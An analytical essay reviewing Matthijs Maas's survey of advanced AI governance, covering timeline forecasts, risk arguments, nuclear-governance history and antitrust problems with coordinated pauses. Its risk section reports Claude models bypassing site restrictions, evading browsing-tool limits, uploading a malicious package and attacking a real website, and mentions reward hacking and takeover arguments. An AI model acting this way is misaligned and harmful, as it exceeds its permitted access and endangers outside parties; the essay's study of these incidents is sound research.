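# Matthijs Maas's literature review of advanced AI governance

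## What the review is and how it was made

Advanced AI governance is a field of research and advocacy on the rules and institutions under which people develop and use powerful AI systems. It draws on law, political science, economics, history and computer science, and much of its work appears outside academic journals, in think-tank reports and forum posts. Matthijs Maas (2023) tried to survey the whole field in *Advanced AI governance*. The review has 116 pages and 797 notes, and it sorts the literature into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options for dealing with it, and work that proposes policy.

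Maas is a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation formerly called the Legal Priorities Project. According to LawAI's staff page, *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*, he has a doctorate in law from Copenhagen, is an associate fellow at Cambridge, and previously worked in diplomacy and at international security think tanks. He has since published a book on global AI governance. The review devotes much space to treaties and arms control, probably because of his background.

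The review came out in November 2023 as the last of four AI Foundations Reports, a series of literature reviews that LawAI had begun publishing that September. Maas wrote the first, on international institutions for AI, with José Jaime Villalobos. His second report covered the metaphors people use for AI and their effects on policy, and his third covered the field's terms and definitions.

A newcomer to AI governance in 2023 could draw on research agendas from several groups, including one that Allan Dafoe produced at Oxford in 2018, and on syllabi such as the governance curriculum of the training organisation BlueDot Impact. But an agenda lists the questions its authors want answered, and a syllabus selects a few good readings, so neither shows much of the work others have already done. Technical AI safety research had literature reviews for that purpose, but Maas found few attempts to map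 the whole governance field.

He set himself five aims:

- to disentangle and consolidate the field, so that researchers can see how lines of work connect and where the gaps are;
- to make it easier to enter, by paying off some of its "research debt", the backlog of work that nobody has yet explained well to outsiders;
- to help researchers on different questions talk to each other;
- to make approaches and policy proposals easier to compare;
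- to contribute to "strategic clarity or coherence".

Maas clarifies the fifth aim in a note that separates three things people in the field tend to conflate. Strategic clarity means having a theory of change, a grounded account of how actions now lead to good outcomes later, that is detailed enough to choose between interventions. Consensus means that nearly everyone shares the same account. Coherence means that people's efforts do not undercut one another, even if they still disagree. Maas doubts that consensus is always desirable, since a portfolio of actors with different views may do better, and a review that catalogues everybody's work fits that view.

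### What counts as relevant

Maas defines advanced AI governance as the study and shaping of governance systems, local or global, that affect how people research, build, deploy and use AI, now or in the future. These systems include norms and processes as well as laws and institutions. The definition also states the purpose of the shaping, which is to "help the world choose the role of advanced AI systems in its future" and get through the transition to that world.

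The wording comes from the third report in the series, Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), where he arrived at it after reviewing how earlier writers had described the field. The first half closely follows one of the definitions of plain "AI governance" that he lists there. He mainly extends that definition to cover the future and adds a purpose.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* contains 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, from "strong AI" to "frontier model". Maas groups them by whether they describe the form of the system, the technical route to it, its effects on society, or some dangerous capability. He thinks the last group may suit regulators best, but he does not settle on a single term. "Advanced AI" remains a loose name for systems that are sophisticated, highly capable or potentially transformative, in any combination.

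Because the subject is so loosely defined, the rules for inclusion matter a lot. Maas includes a work if it meets any of four criteria. He does not label entries by criterion, but the notes contain plausible examples of each.

- The work is explicitly about governing future, potentially transformative AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), in which Markus Anderljung and colleagues propose safety standards, registration and compliance mechanisms for the most capable models, is a plain case.
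- The work is about governing today's AI, and at least some of its authors care what follows for later systems. Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum's 2021 article on the corporate governance of AI fits. Baum had earlier co-written a model of how superintelligence might lead to catastrophe.
- The work is about today's AI and its authors probably had no such concern, but it contains usable lessons. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", documents in which developers report how a model performs under different conditions and for different groups of people.
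- The work is not about AI. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013) is about environmental hazards. Maas uses it as evidence that the fear of raising a false alarm has often delayed regulation, even though false alarms were rare.

Maas intends the last criterion to admit many studies that never mention AI. Research qualifies if it helps with some part of the problem, whatever its author's motives, politics or vocabulary. Dafoe had similarly argued, in a passage Maas quotes in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, that the missing pieces for any given problem might be scattered across many disciplines. Also, in 2023 nobody had much experience of governing very powerful AI, so anyone who wanted to know how well secrecy holds, or whether a treaty survives a change in the technology it covers, had to look at nuclear weapons or satellites.

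Some of the sources Maas cites relate to AI governance only indirectly. Under ways to influence how courts treat AI, for example, he cites a randomised field experiment on whether Wikipedia articles affect judges' legal reasoning. Courts will set precedents for AI, and the articles judges look up could influence those precedents.

The third and fourth criteria cover work with lessons that the field draws on or could draw on. The word "could" excludes very little, because a skilled writer could find such lessons in almost any history of a technology. Readers can therefore use the criteria to see why a given study was eligible, but not why Maas chose it over a similar study that he left out.

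### The vocabulary

The review's organising terms also come from *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. They appear in an appendix of nine auxiliary terms, separate from the 101 definitions. Maas defines most of the nine using terms that come earlier in the appendix.

A *strategic parameter* is a feature of the world that largely determines what kind of governance problem AI poses, such as whether AI systems keep getting more capable as developers train them with more computing power. Maas distinguishes technical parameters (how fast AI advances, what the dangers are, how hard it is to make systems do what their developers intend), deployment parameters (who will build the systems and how they will behave) and governance parameters (which interventions can work, and when).

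If computing power matters that much, the few companies that supply it become *key actors*, and so do the governments that regulate them. A key actor is a person or body whose decisions significantly affect how advanced AI turns out, directly or through other people's decisions. Maas's list includes ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. He uses the term *key decision* only for a choice that directly affects the outcome and is hard to reverse.

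Key actors act through *levers*, which are tools they can use to shape AI development, the strategic parameters, or the choices of other key actors. Export controls on chips would be a lever for a government.

Most people who worry about AI hold no such lever, but they may have a *pathway to influence*, a means of getting a key actor to use its levers or refrain from using them. Examples include advising officials and running training courses for judges. Using a pathway requires *assets*, such as technical findings, networks of advocates, and persuasive narratives. A *policy product* is an asset that consists of a specific proposal someone can present to a key actor, such as Yonadav Shavit's 2023 scheme for detecting forbidden training runs by monitoring chips.

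The chain runs in that order because a mistake at the first step undermines the later ones. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas points out that if advanced AI still requires a scientific breakthrough, a small team without a large computing budget might suddenly build it. Controls on chips would then miss that team. This is why he treats strategic parameters as the underlying cruxes between rival approaches. Two people may disagree about export controls because they have different views of how AI progress works.

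Some of the review's categories overlap. Maas defines both levers and pathways as "a tool or intervention", and the same item can appear as both. An internal audit team is a lever of AI companies in one list and a pathway to influencing them in another. Government regulation is a lever of legislatures and also a pathway to influencing company decisions. Whether a tool counts as a lever or a pathway depends on who is using it to influence whom. Maas seems to have noticed the difficulty. In October 2023 he restricted pathways to actors who "are not themselves key actors", which would rule out a legislature that regulates a company. By November he had softened this to actors who "may not" be key actors.

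A larger gap is that the field has not worked out what a beneficial outcome would be, as Maas concedes in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, even though all these terms depend on some idea of one.

### How the pages divide

Maas structures the review around this vocabulary. Part I covers strategic parameters and lessons from theory, formal models, history and ethics. Part II lists key actors, their levers, and the pathways to influencing those actors. Part III covers theories of change, rules of thumb for making policy, and the proposals themselves, which Maas treats as assets and products.

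The three parts differ greatly in size. In the table of contents, Part I runs from page 12 to 71, Part II from 71 to 104, and Part III from 104 to 116. The subsection on history takes up about twenty pages of Part I, more than the whole of Part III.

According to Maas, the imbalance exists because researchers had done more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting solutions. That is probably true, but it can't be the whole explanation. The fourth criterion lets Part I draw on the history of every other technology, while the proposals in Part III are nearly all about AI. Maas had also covered international institutions at length in the first report of the series, and he mostly refers readers to it for those proposals. The twelve pages of proposals therefore understate how much people had proposed by 2023.

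Maas does not say how many studies he reviewed, and the 797 notes are not a count of them. Some notes list many works (the one on "artificial general intelligence" has eleven), and others repeat works from elsewhere. One paper by the lawyer Silja Vöneky appears in at least four notes.

### How Maas found the works, and what he left out

Maas says what kinds of source he covered (peer-reviewed articles, books, reports and web forums) and what makes a work eligible, but he doesn't describe a repeatable procedure for finding and selecting works, as a systematic review would. Such a review names the databases and search terms used, and reports how many studies its authors screened and how many they rejected.

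In the acknowledgements, Maas thanks thirty people for comments, and in scattered notes he credits individuals with suggesting particular sources. Several of the thirty, including Cihon, Schuett, Jeffrey Ding and Charlotte Stix, also wrote works in the review. So the collection seems to have come at least partly from what Maas, a well-connected researcher, and his colleagues had read. In a young field that publishes many of its ideas on forums, this approach may well find more than a database search would. It is also likely to favour work by people who already know each other, and without a search record, outsiders can't check how much it did.

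Maas estimates that he captured "at best ~70%" of the work on many of the questions, and likely less. He doesn't say how he arrived at the figure, and it can't be tested without a count of what exists, so it is best taken as an informed guess. One cause he names for the shortfall is that much of the field's important work was unpublished, and he left out drafts apart from a few forthcoming pieces, which he cites with their authors' consent.

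Maas makes three further disclaimers. Including a work does not mean he endorses its conclusions. He lists policy proposals "without comparison or prioritization", which is in slight tension with his aim of making them easier to compare. Listing them side by side helps, but the reader still has to compare them. Where an entry has no source, Maas intends this to show that he found little work on the subject, and so to point to a gap.

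Entries without a source are a useful way to mark possible gaps in the literature, but they are unreliable because, as Maas admits, he may have missed the work. A source may also appear elsewhere in the review. "Bans or moratoria" has no source in the list of what legislatures can do, yet in Part III Maas cites several proposals for pausing or permanently halting AI development. A blank entry is therefore only a reason to look further. Maas suggests going straight to a topic of interest instead of reading from the top, and citing the original works directly.

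The review was very current when it appeared, with notes citing works from as late as the month of publication. Maas called it a living document and said he would try to update and reissue it from time to time, but he does not appear to have done so. In September 2026 the web version of *Advanced AI Governance* still had the text of November 2023, which describes the European AI Board as "proposed" and a UN digital compact as due in 2024. LawAI's selection of Maas's recent publications runs to May 2026 and includes no new edition.

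## The kinds of evidence about the problem

Part I of *Advanced AI Governance* is about what kind of problem AI poses. Most of the research it covers tries to determine the three sets of strategic parameters.

The technical parameters concern the AI systems. They include whether today's methods will produce far more capable AI if developers simply add computing power and data, and whether capabilities will rise steadily or jump, with or without warning. They also include how hard alignment (making a system do what its developers intend) is, and whether companies might solve it anyway while building products.

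The deployment parameters concern the people who build and release the systems. They include how many developers are near the frontier, which countries they are in, and which firms control inputs that everyone else needs, such as advanced chips. They also include whether the leading companies will hold back a risky model or "race forward" with only a token effort at safety.

The governance parameters concern the conditions under which anyone could intervene. They include whether a serious accident would move the public and officials to act, which existing laws (such as competition law) apply to AI companies, and whether governments have the staff and skill to enforce an AI statute.

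The best policy can depend heavily on whether capabilities jump. If they rise gradually, small accidents will probably come before large ones. A government can then require companies to report incidents and tighten the rules as it learns, and it has good reason not to legislate early, since early rules may target the wrong thing. But if a single training run can turn a harmless kind of system into a dangerous one, the first serious incident may be a catastrophe. The government would then want checks before and during training, and an official who already has the legal power to stop a run. Other parameters matter too, since that power achieves little if half the frontier developers work in another jurisdiction.

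### When advanced AI might arrive

Maas arranges the evidence on timelines from abstract to concrete, and he says this order does not rank the evidence by strength.

Outside-view arguments, which forecast from the record of comparable cases, are among the most abstract evidence. Some extrapolate long-run economic growth, and others are based on how often past predictions about technology came true. A method called semi-informative priors uses little more than how long people have tried to build advanced AI and how much effort they have put in.

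Laplace's rule of succession is a simplified example of how this works. If people have tried for *n* years and failed, the rule gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that they will succeed within the next *m* years. Applied in 2023, it gives a 28% chance of success by 2050 if the count starts in 1956, when AI research got its name, and 69% if it starts in 2012, when deep learning took off. Published versions are more careful, but they also depend on a choice of starting point and comparison class that the historical record can't settle. This kind of evidence is good for showing that advanced AI within decades is not extremely unlikely, but poor for judging whether it would arrive in 2035 or 2060.

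Another kind of evidence is judgment, gathered from surveys of experts, structured rounds of expert opinion, prediction platforms, and financial markets. The market argument is that investors who expected explosive growth soon would want to borrow against it now, pushing up real interest rates. Rates had not risen that way, which suggested that investors did not believe in short AI timelines. Judgment can draw on things no model includes, but it is hard to audit. Maas also warns of "deference cycles", in which a few people's views shape everyone else's until many forecasters seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

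Inside-view models try to forecast from how AI development works. The best known in 2023 was Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors". It estimates how much computation it would take to train a model about as large as the human brain, projects how fast the cost of computation will fall, and calculates when a developer could afford the training run. The research group Epoch AI built a "direct approach" that estimates the computation needed from scaling laws, the measured relation between the computation used to train a model and its performance, instead of from the brain. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Epoch's default settings gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2036, though Epoch did not present this as its staff's overall view.

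The advantage of such models is that a critic can dispute one input and see how the forecast changes. But the models can't show that the anchor is right. If training on the scale of the brain is not enough, or is far more than enough, the forecast will be wrong even if it projects chip prices accurately.

By 2026 modellers had better inputs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the AI Futures Model, which originally relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures "time horizons", the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. METR's *Notes* include a simplified version by Thomas Kwa from February 2026, which has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model, so the two are not independent,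 and forecasters can evidently defer to each other by sharing models as well as opinions.

### Where the timeline evidence clashes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) points to a later date. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

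The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply very roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% times 50%), so they don't think it more likely than not by then.

A median also hides much disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates the speed of AI progress. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and AI had done so by November 2026. In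 the 2026 survey the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR had measured one of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, so most of the growth expected by December had happened by early May. Both results came sooner than the panel's medians suggested, though neither refutes the forecast it bears on, let alone a forecast about 2050.

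In November 2026 OpenAI published an unusual set of data on the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of its base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not yet trained further to reason and assist. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. It is the average of −log *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of what AI systems can do comes from getting better at predicting text, and that developers should therefore track this measure together.

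*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Cotra also built the biological anchors model.

The steep line covers only nine months, so the sevenfold acceleration may be easier to reconcile with a median of 2050 than it sounds. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated human research at once and caught up on computing power. If so, much of the drop is a one-off. gw does not insist that this is true, but treats it as the default explanation unless a better one is found.

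Loss also leaves out much of what models learn. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being almost three years apart. Someone tracking only loss from 2023 to 2025 would have missed most of the progress. The case for acceleration also rests on other measures. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models.

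The panel's forecasts and the loss data disagree less directly than the headlines suggest, because they measure different things. Converting one into the other would require knowing what level of loss corresponds to a system that can do every desk job cheaply, and nobody knows that. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the chart. The loss data are a reason to move some probability towards earlier dates, but by much less than a factor of seven. Even without that shift, the panel's range of dates is wide enough to matter for policy. Its median expert put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039, given that it arrives this century, and a treaty that takes 15 years to negotiate would come too late in that case.

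### Arguments that AI is dangerous

For risk, Maas again sorts the general arguments by type: analogy, conceptual argument and evidence from existing systems.

Some of the analogies are historical. Humans came to dominate other species through intelligence, and the conquistadors overthrew empires with what Maas calls relatively minor technological advantages. Others concern known problems of control. Economists study how an employer can get an agent to act in the employer's interest, and lawyers know that no contract can specify every situation in advance. Such analogies show that a mechanism exists somewhere, which helps answer someone who thinks the whole idea is absurd. They don't show how likely the same thing is with AI, and other causes usually contributed to the outcome, as smallpox and many local allies did for the conquistadors.

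Conceptual arguments start from premises about how developers train AI, or about competition, which may favour systems whose undesirable traits help them win. These arguments are useful because they show where people disagree. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, one of the takeover accounts that Maas lists, breaks the argument into six steps, from whether people can build the relevant systems by 2070 to whether the resulting loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. A critic who thinks alignment will be easy can see which step to dispute. Carlsmith gave each step a probability and multiplied them to get about 5%, an estimate he later raised to more than 10%. But the estimate is only as reliable as those probabilities, which are one person's judgments.

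The evidence from existing systems was thin in 2023. Much of it came from simple environments, such as the boat-racing game in which an OpenAI agent learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Maas also collected examples of separate elements of a takeover scenario, several of which did not involve AI acting on its own. He cited ChaosGPT, which a person had told to destroy humanity, as an example of acquiring harmful goals, Bitcoin's unknown creator Satoshi Nakamoto as an example of accumulating money anonymously, and computer worms as an example of self-replication. These examples show that each element is possible, but not that one system has combined them.

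By late 2026 developers were reporting failures on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of failure. Its model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) that the company had cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

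More serious cases had emerged over the summer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an evaluator told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

Real incidents leave transcripts, so researchers can change one detail and rerun the episode. This lets them test whether models attacked only because they believed what they had been told. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. This is much better evidence than an anecdote because it rules out the false briefing as the full explanation.

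Unlike the boat race, these reports involve general-purpose systems and outside parties who could have been hurt, and some include a test of the cause. But according to Anthropic, Claude never strayed from its assigned exercise, coordinated with other agents or hid its actions in the cybersecurity cases, so those cases lend little support to scenarios that depend on concealment or long-term plans.

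They also don't yield a rate. Dividing a handful of incidents by 481 million transcripts gives a tiny number, but most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. The October report covers testing and the company's own use, and it omits details to protect the sites. Systematic evidence from customers' use would be a better guide to how often such things happen in ordinary work.

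### Theory, models and ethics

Maas groups the remaining approaches as "other lenses" because they don't measure the parameters directly. One of these is theory, which provides categories. For example, one scheme divides AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural effects, such as a technology that makes war more likely without anyone misusing it. A regulator who thinks only about accidents and misuse may miss the structural effects. Categories can also mislead, and Maas cites critics who object to calling AI competition an "arms race" on definitional, empirical and rhetorical grounds.

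Formal models derive consequences from stated assumptions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a well-known example by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's *s*. Because caution makes a team less likely to win, rivals cut corners. Surprisingly, the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, so transparency doesn't always help. But this result depends on the assumptions that safety slows a team down and that only one team can win. If safe products sell better, teams have less incentive to cut corners.

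Wargames model a situation with people instead of equations. In March 2026, METR's staff ran one in which they pretended to have AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours. Such exercises can reveal a step that planners forgot, but they only show how players behave when nothing is at stake.

Ethics and political theory address what good governance of AI would be, both in its results and in how people reach decisions. Data on timelines can't settle that question, but people's answers to it affect how they read the data, as the historical cases show.

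### What history can prove

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would manage all dangerous nuclear work, with inspections and with penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not surrender its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

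Maas lists the Baruch Plan twice, once as a case of governments backing an ambitious early proposal and once under "historical successes" in shaping technology governance. The second entry includes the plan's "ultimate failure". He may have put it there because of its early momentum, but readers can't rely on the review's headings to tell whether a case succeeded.

The nonproliferation record looks much better. Maas reports that 74 states decided at some point to build or use nuclear reactors, and that observers considered 69 of them potentially able to pursue nuclear weapons. Ten acquired them, and seven started programmes but abandoned them. He calls this an "imperfect but remarkably robust" record.

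The Baruch Plan was an attempt to get rivals to give up a decisive technology while one of them had a monopoly on it, whereas nonproliferation is mostly an attempt by states that have the weapon to stop others from getting it. The Baruch Plan is therefore a worrying precedent for a joint halt to frontier AI by the United States and China, though the record of nonproliferation offers some encouragement for keeping dangerous systems from spreading to more countries. The two also have different standards of success, and ten nuclear states is a disaster by Baruch's. Maas lists the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty among the failures too, because other states have repeatedly contested a regime they see as unequal.

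It is also unclear how much the regime contributed to this record. Maas reports evidence of a deliberate decision not to seek weapons for only 14 to 23 states. If the groups don't overlap, that leaves 29 to 38 capable states with no evidence that they ever seriously considered seeking weapons. Treaties may have kept the question from arising, or those states may never have wanted a bomb. Five of the ten had tested weapons before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Maas attributes the outcome to norms, treaties, American pressure, export controls and domestic politics, and a count of states can't separate their effects.

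The comparison between nuclear bombs and AI works better for training frontier models than for stopping a finished model from spreading. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to track. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, but the finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it.

Other cases in the review point in opposite directions even when the technology is the same:

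- The United States leaked the design of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, to the Soviet Union. It later failed to give the same technology to Pakistan, a partner, because its own laws forbade the export.
- Secrecy protected the early development of the atomic bomb, but Cold War secrecy did little to stop proliferation, and the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan sold nuclear secrets.
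- China spent years trying to copy American stealth aircraft. It had blueprints, former engineers and access to a crashed F-117, and still had limited success. Stolen information is apparently not enough when much of the skill is in people's hands and organisations.

Pairs like these are probably the most useful part of the history section, because readers can compare the cases and ask what differed between them. In the first pair, domestic law was the obstacle, and a government that wants to share AI safety techniques with a rival could check now for similar legal obstacles.

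Counting the cases in Maas's collection wouldn't show how often treaties or export controls work, because he gathered cases that researchers had already written about, and people write more about dramatic successes and failures than about middling results. A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. For example, the United States cancelled its nuclear-powered cruise missile, which counts against the claim that states never give up a promising weapon. A case can also show a way for rules to fail, as when the Soviet Union designed an orbital bombardment system that evaded the 1967 ban on stationing such weapons "in orbit".

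To estimate how often something happens, a researcher has to define the full set of cases before looking at the outcomes. The count of 69 states comes close to this, as does the European review of environmental hazards, which covered nearly 100 cases and found few false alarms. But the review included only hazards for which someone had invoked the precautionary principle. Maas's examples of premature legal attention, including weather modification, deep seabed mining and self-driving cars, come from outside that set, and nobody has counted how many other such cases there are.

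## Who can govern AI, by what means, and what has been proposed

Part II of *Advanced AI Governance* moves from the problem to the people and bodies that could address it. Maas lists the key actors in one chapter and their levers in the next. The table pairs some of these actors with some of their levers.

| Group | Some of the actors | Some of their levers |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Baidu, Microsoft | Safety evaluations, responsible scaling policies, ethics boards, internal audit, board power to pause research |
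| Industry and academia | Frontier Model Forum, AI conferences, GitHub | Codes of conduct, incident databases, third-party audits, publication norms, coordinated pauses |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | ASML, TSMC, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services | Stock-and-flow accounting, operating licences, inspections, performance caps or shutdown mechanisms in chips |
| Governments | United States, China, EU, United Kingdom | New AI statutes, licensing, antitrust and liability law, export controls, court rulings, nationalisation |
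| Civil society and media | Human Rights Watch, Bellingcat, the film industry | Investigative journalism, strikes, shareholder votes, class actions, protest, boycotts |
| International bodies | UN agencies, OECD, G7, standards organisations | Technical standards, treaty negotiations, scientific panels, inspections, sanctions |

A responsible scaling policy is a developer's promise to add stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Stock-and-flow accounting tracks how many advanced chips exist and who receives them. The ways Maas lists for developers to cooperate include the "windfall clause", a promise to share extreme profits widely, and the "assist clause", a promise to help a rival finish safely instead of racing it. OpenAI's 2018 charter has one, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence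 first.

Maas lists the levers for governing AI side by side, but they differ greatly in how many people must agree before anyone can use them. A company's board can vote to pause its research. A shutdown mechanism in chips needs a designer to build it, customers or a government to accept it, and someone everyone trusts to control it. International bodies can usually inspect only where states have consented.

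His coverage of governments is also uneven. For the United States he lists export controls, visa rules, the Defense Production Act, nationalisation and the "born secret" doctrine, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone creates it. China gets three short entries: AI regulations, standards, and activity in international institutions. The imbalance probably has more to do with what the field had studied than with what the Chinese government can do.

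### Entries that have dated or may mislead

Maas took his list of leading Western labs from an April 2023 Financial Times article, and his Chinese list from a July 2022 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group. DeepSeek and Moonshot, now two of China's leading developers, are on neither list because both started in 2023, after the report was published. Maas did allow for "future frontier labs, currently not known". Two of the firms he names, Inflection and Adept, lost their founders and much of their staff in 2024, to Microsoft and Amazon respectively.

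Some government levers are also no longer in place. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, and the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive later that year. Maas also lists the Supreme Court's ruling in *Gonzalez v. Google* as having implications for whether platforms are immune from suits over algorithmic recommendations. That entry was doubtful from the start, because the Court had declined to decide the question in May 2023.

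The market shares for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train most large models, could mislead a reader more seriously. Maas gives Intel 62%, Nvidia 20% and AMD 18%, so anyone using these figures to choose which chip designer to regulate would start with Intel.

The GPU entry has no note of its own, but the general note on hardware suppliers cites Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua's *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), which gives the same three percentages and shows a graph by the market research firm Jon Peddie Research. That firm's GPU series covers personal computers and includes the basic graphics built into ordinary processors. Dow's *Q4’21 sees a nominal rise in GPU and PC shipments quarter-to-quarter* gives Nvidia 81% of the separate ("discrete") graphics chips for PCs at the end of 2021. According to PC Gamer's *Intel is already matching AMD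 for gaming graphics market share*, Intel had 71% of the market at the end of 2022 if built-in graphics are included and 9% if they are excluded, while Nvidia had 17% and 82%.

The 62% almost certainly includes millions of office laptops, although the exact quarter it comes from is unclear. Even the discrete figures are for PCs, whereas developers train large models in data centres. American Affairs puts Nvidia's share of the most advanced AI chip designs at 80–95%.

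### Reaching the people who hold the levers

The pathways let everyone else influence the actors who can govern AI. Maas suggests that people can influence a government by becoming advisers with regular access, supplying technical information that officials can act on, or spreading a framing or legal analogy. They can influence courts by publishing new legal arguments or training judges. Technical experts can join the committees that draft standards, and campaigners can persuade a "gatekeeper" such as Human Rights Watch to take up an issue.

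One way to influence AI developers is to rewrite a company's charter so that its directors may choose caution over profit. Employees can also put their concerns in writing. A company with written warnings on file is more likely to lose in court if something goes wrong, which gives it a reason to be more careful.

A few proposals in the review would bypass decision-makers and build law into the AI system. One is "law-following AI", meaning systems designed to obey the law, and another would give systems the duties of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. These are technical research programmes that depend on developers being able to make a system do what they intend.

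Maas groups the pathways by the actor they influence. In a note, he credits his colleague Suzanne Van Arsdale with pointing out that some pathways may suit a particular lever better than a particular actor. He adds that a real analysis of an intervention would usually consider the actor, lever and pathway together.

### An example: rivals who want to slow down together

Whether competing developers will race is a strategic parameter that affects which governance levers are suitable. In July 2026, senior staff at several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If each company fears being overtaken, the obvious lever is one they use together, such as the "evaluation-based coordinated pauses" that Maas lists.

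*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some work and notifies the others, who also pause related work. They resume once adequate safeguards are in place. Alaga and Schuett warned that the scheme might violate antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product.

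Maas also lists antitrust law among the laws that legislatures could apply to AI or amend, and "antitrust enforcement" among his American levers. The matching pathway is to "ensure competition law frameworks enable cooperation on safety".

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

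In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own. If this position were applied to Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the developer of the failed model could pause, but the companies could not agree that the others would pause too. This would defeat most of the scheme's purpose, which is to keep a cautious company from falling behind.

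The case has obvious weaknesses. US antitrust law bans agreements, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone does not prove an agreement. When four executives publicly praise an idea on the same day, it looks like more than coincidence, but it may fall short of an agreement. If a court did find an agreement, good intentions might not save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that barred its members from competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids endangered public safety.

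Amodei had anticipated the problem and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. In the review's terms, such a waiver is a policy product for opening the pathway. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work.

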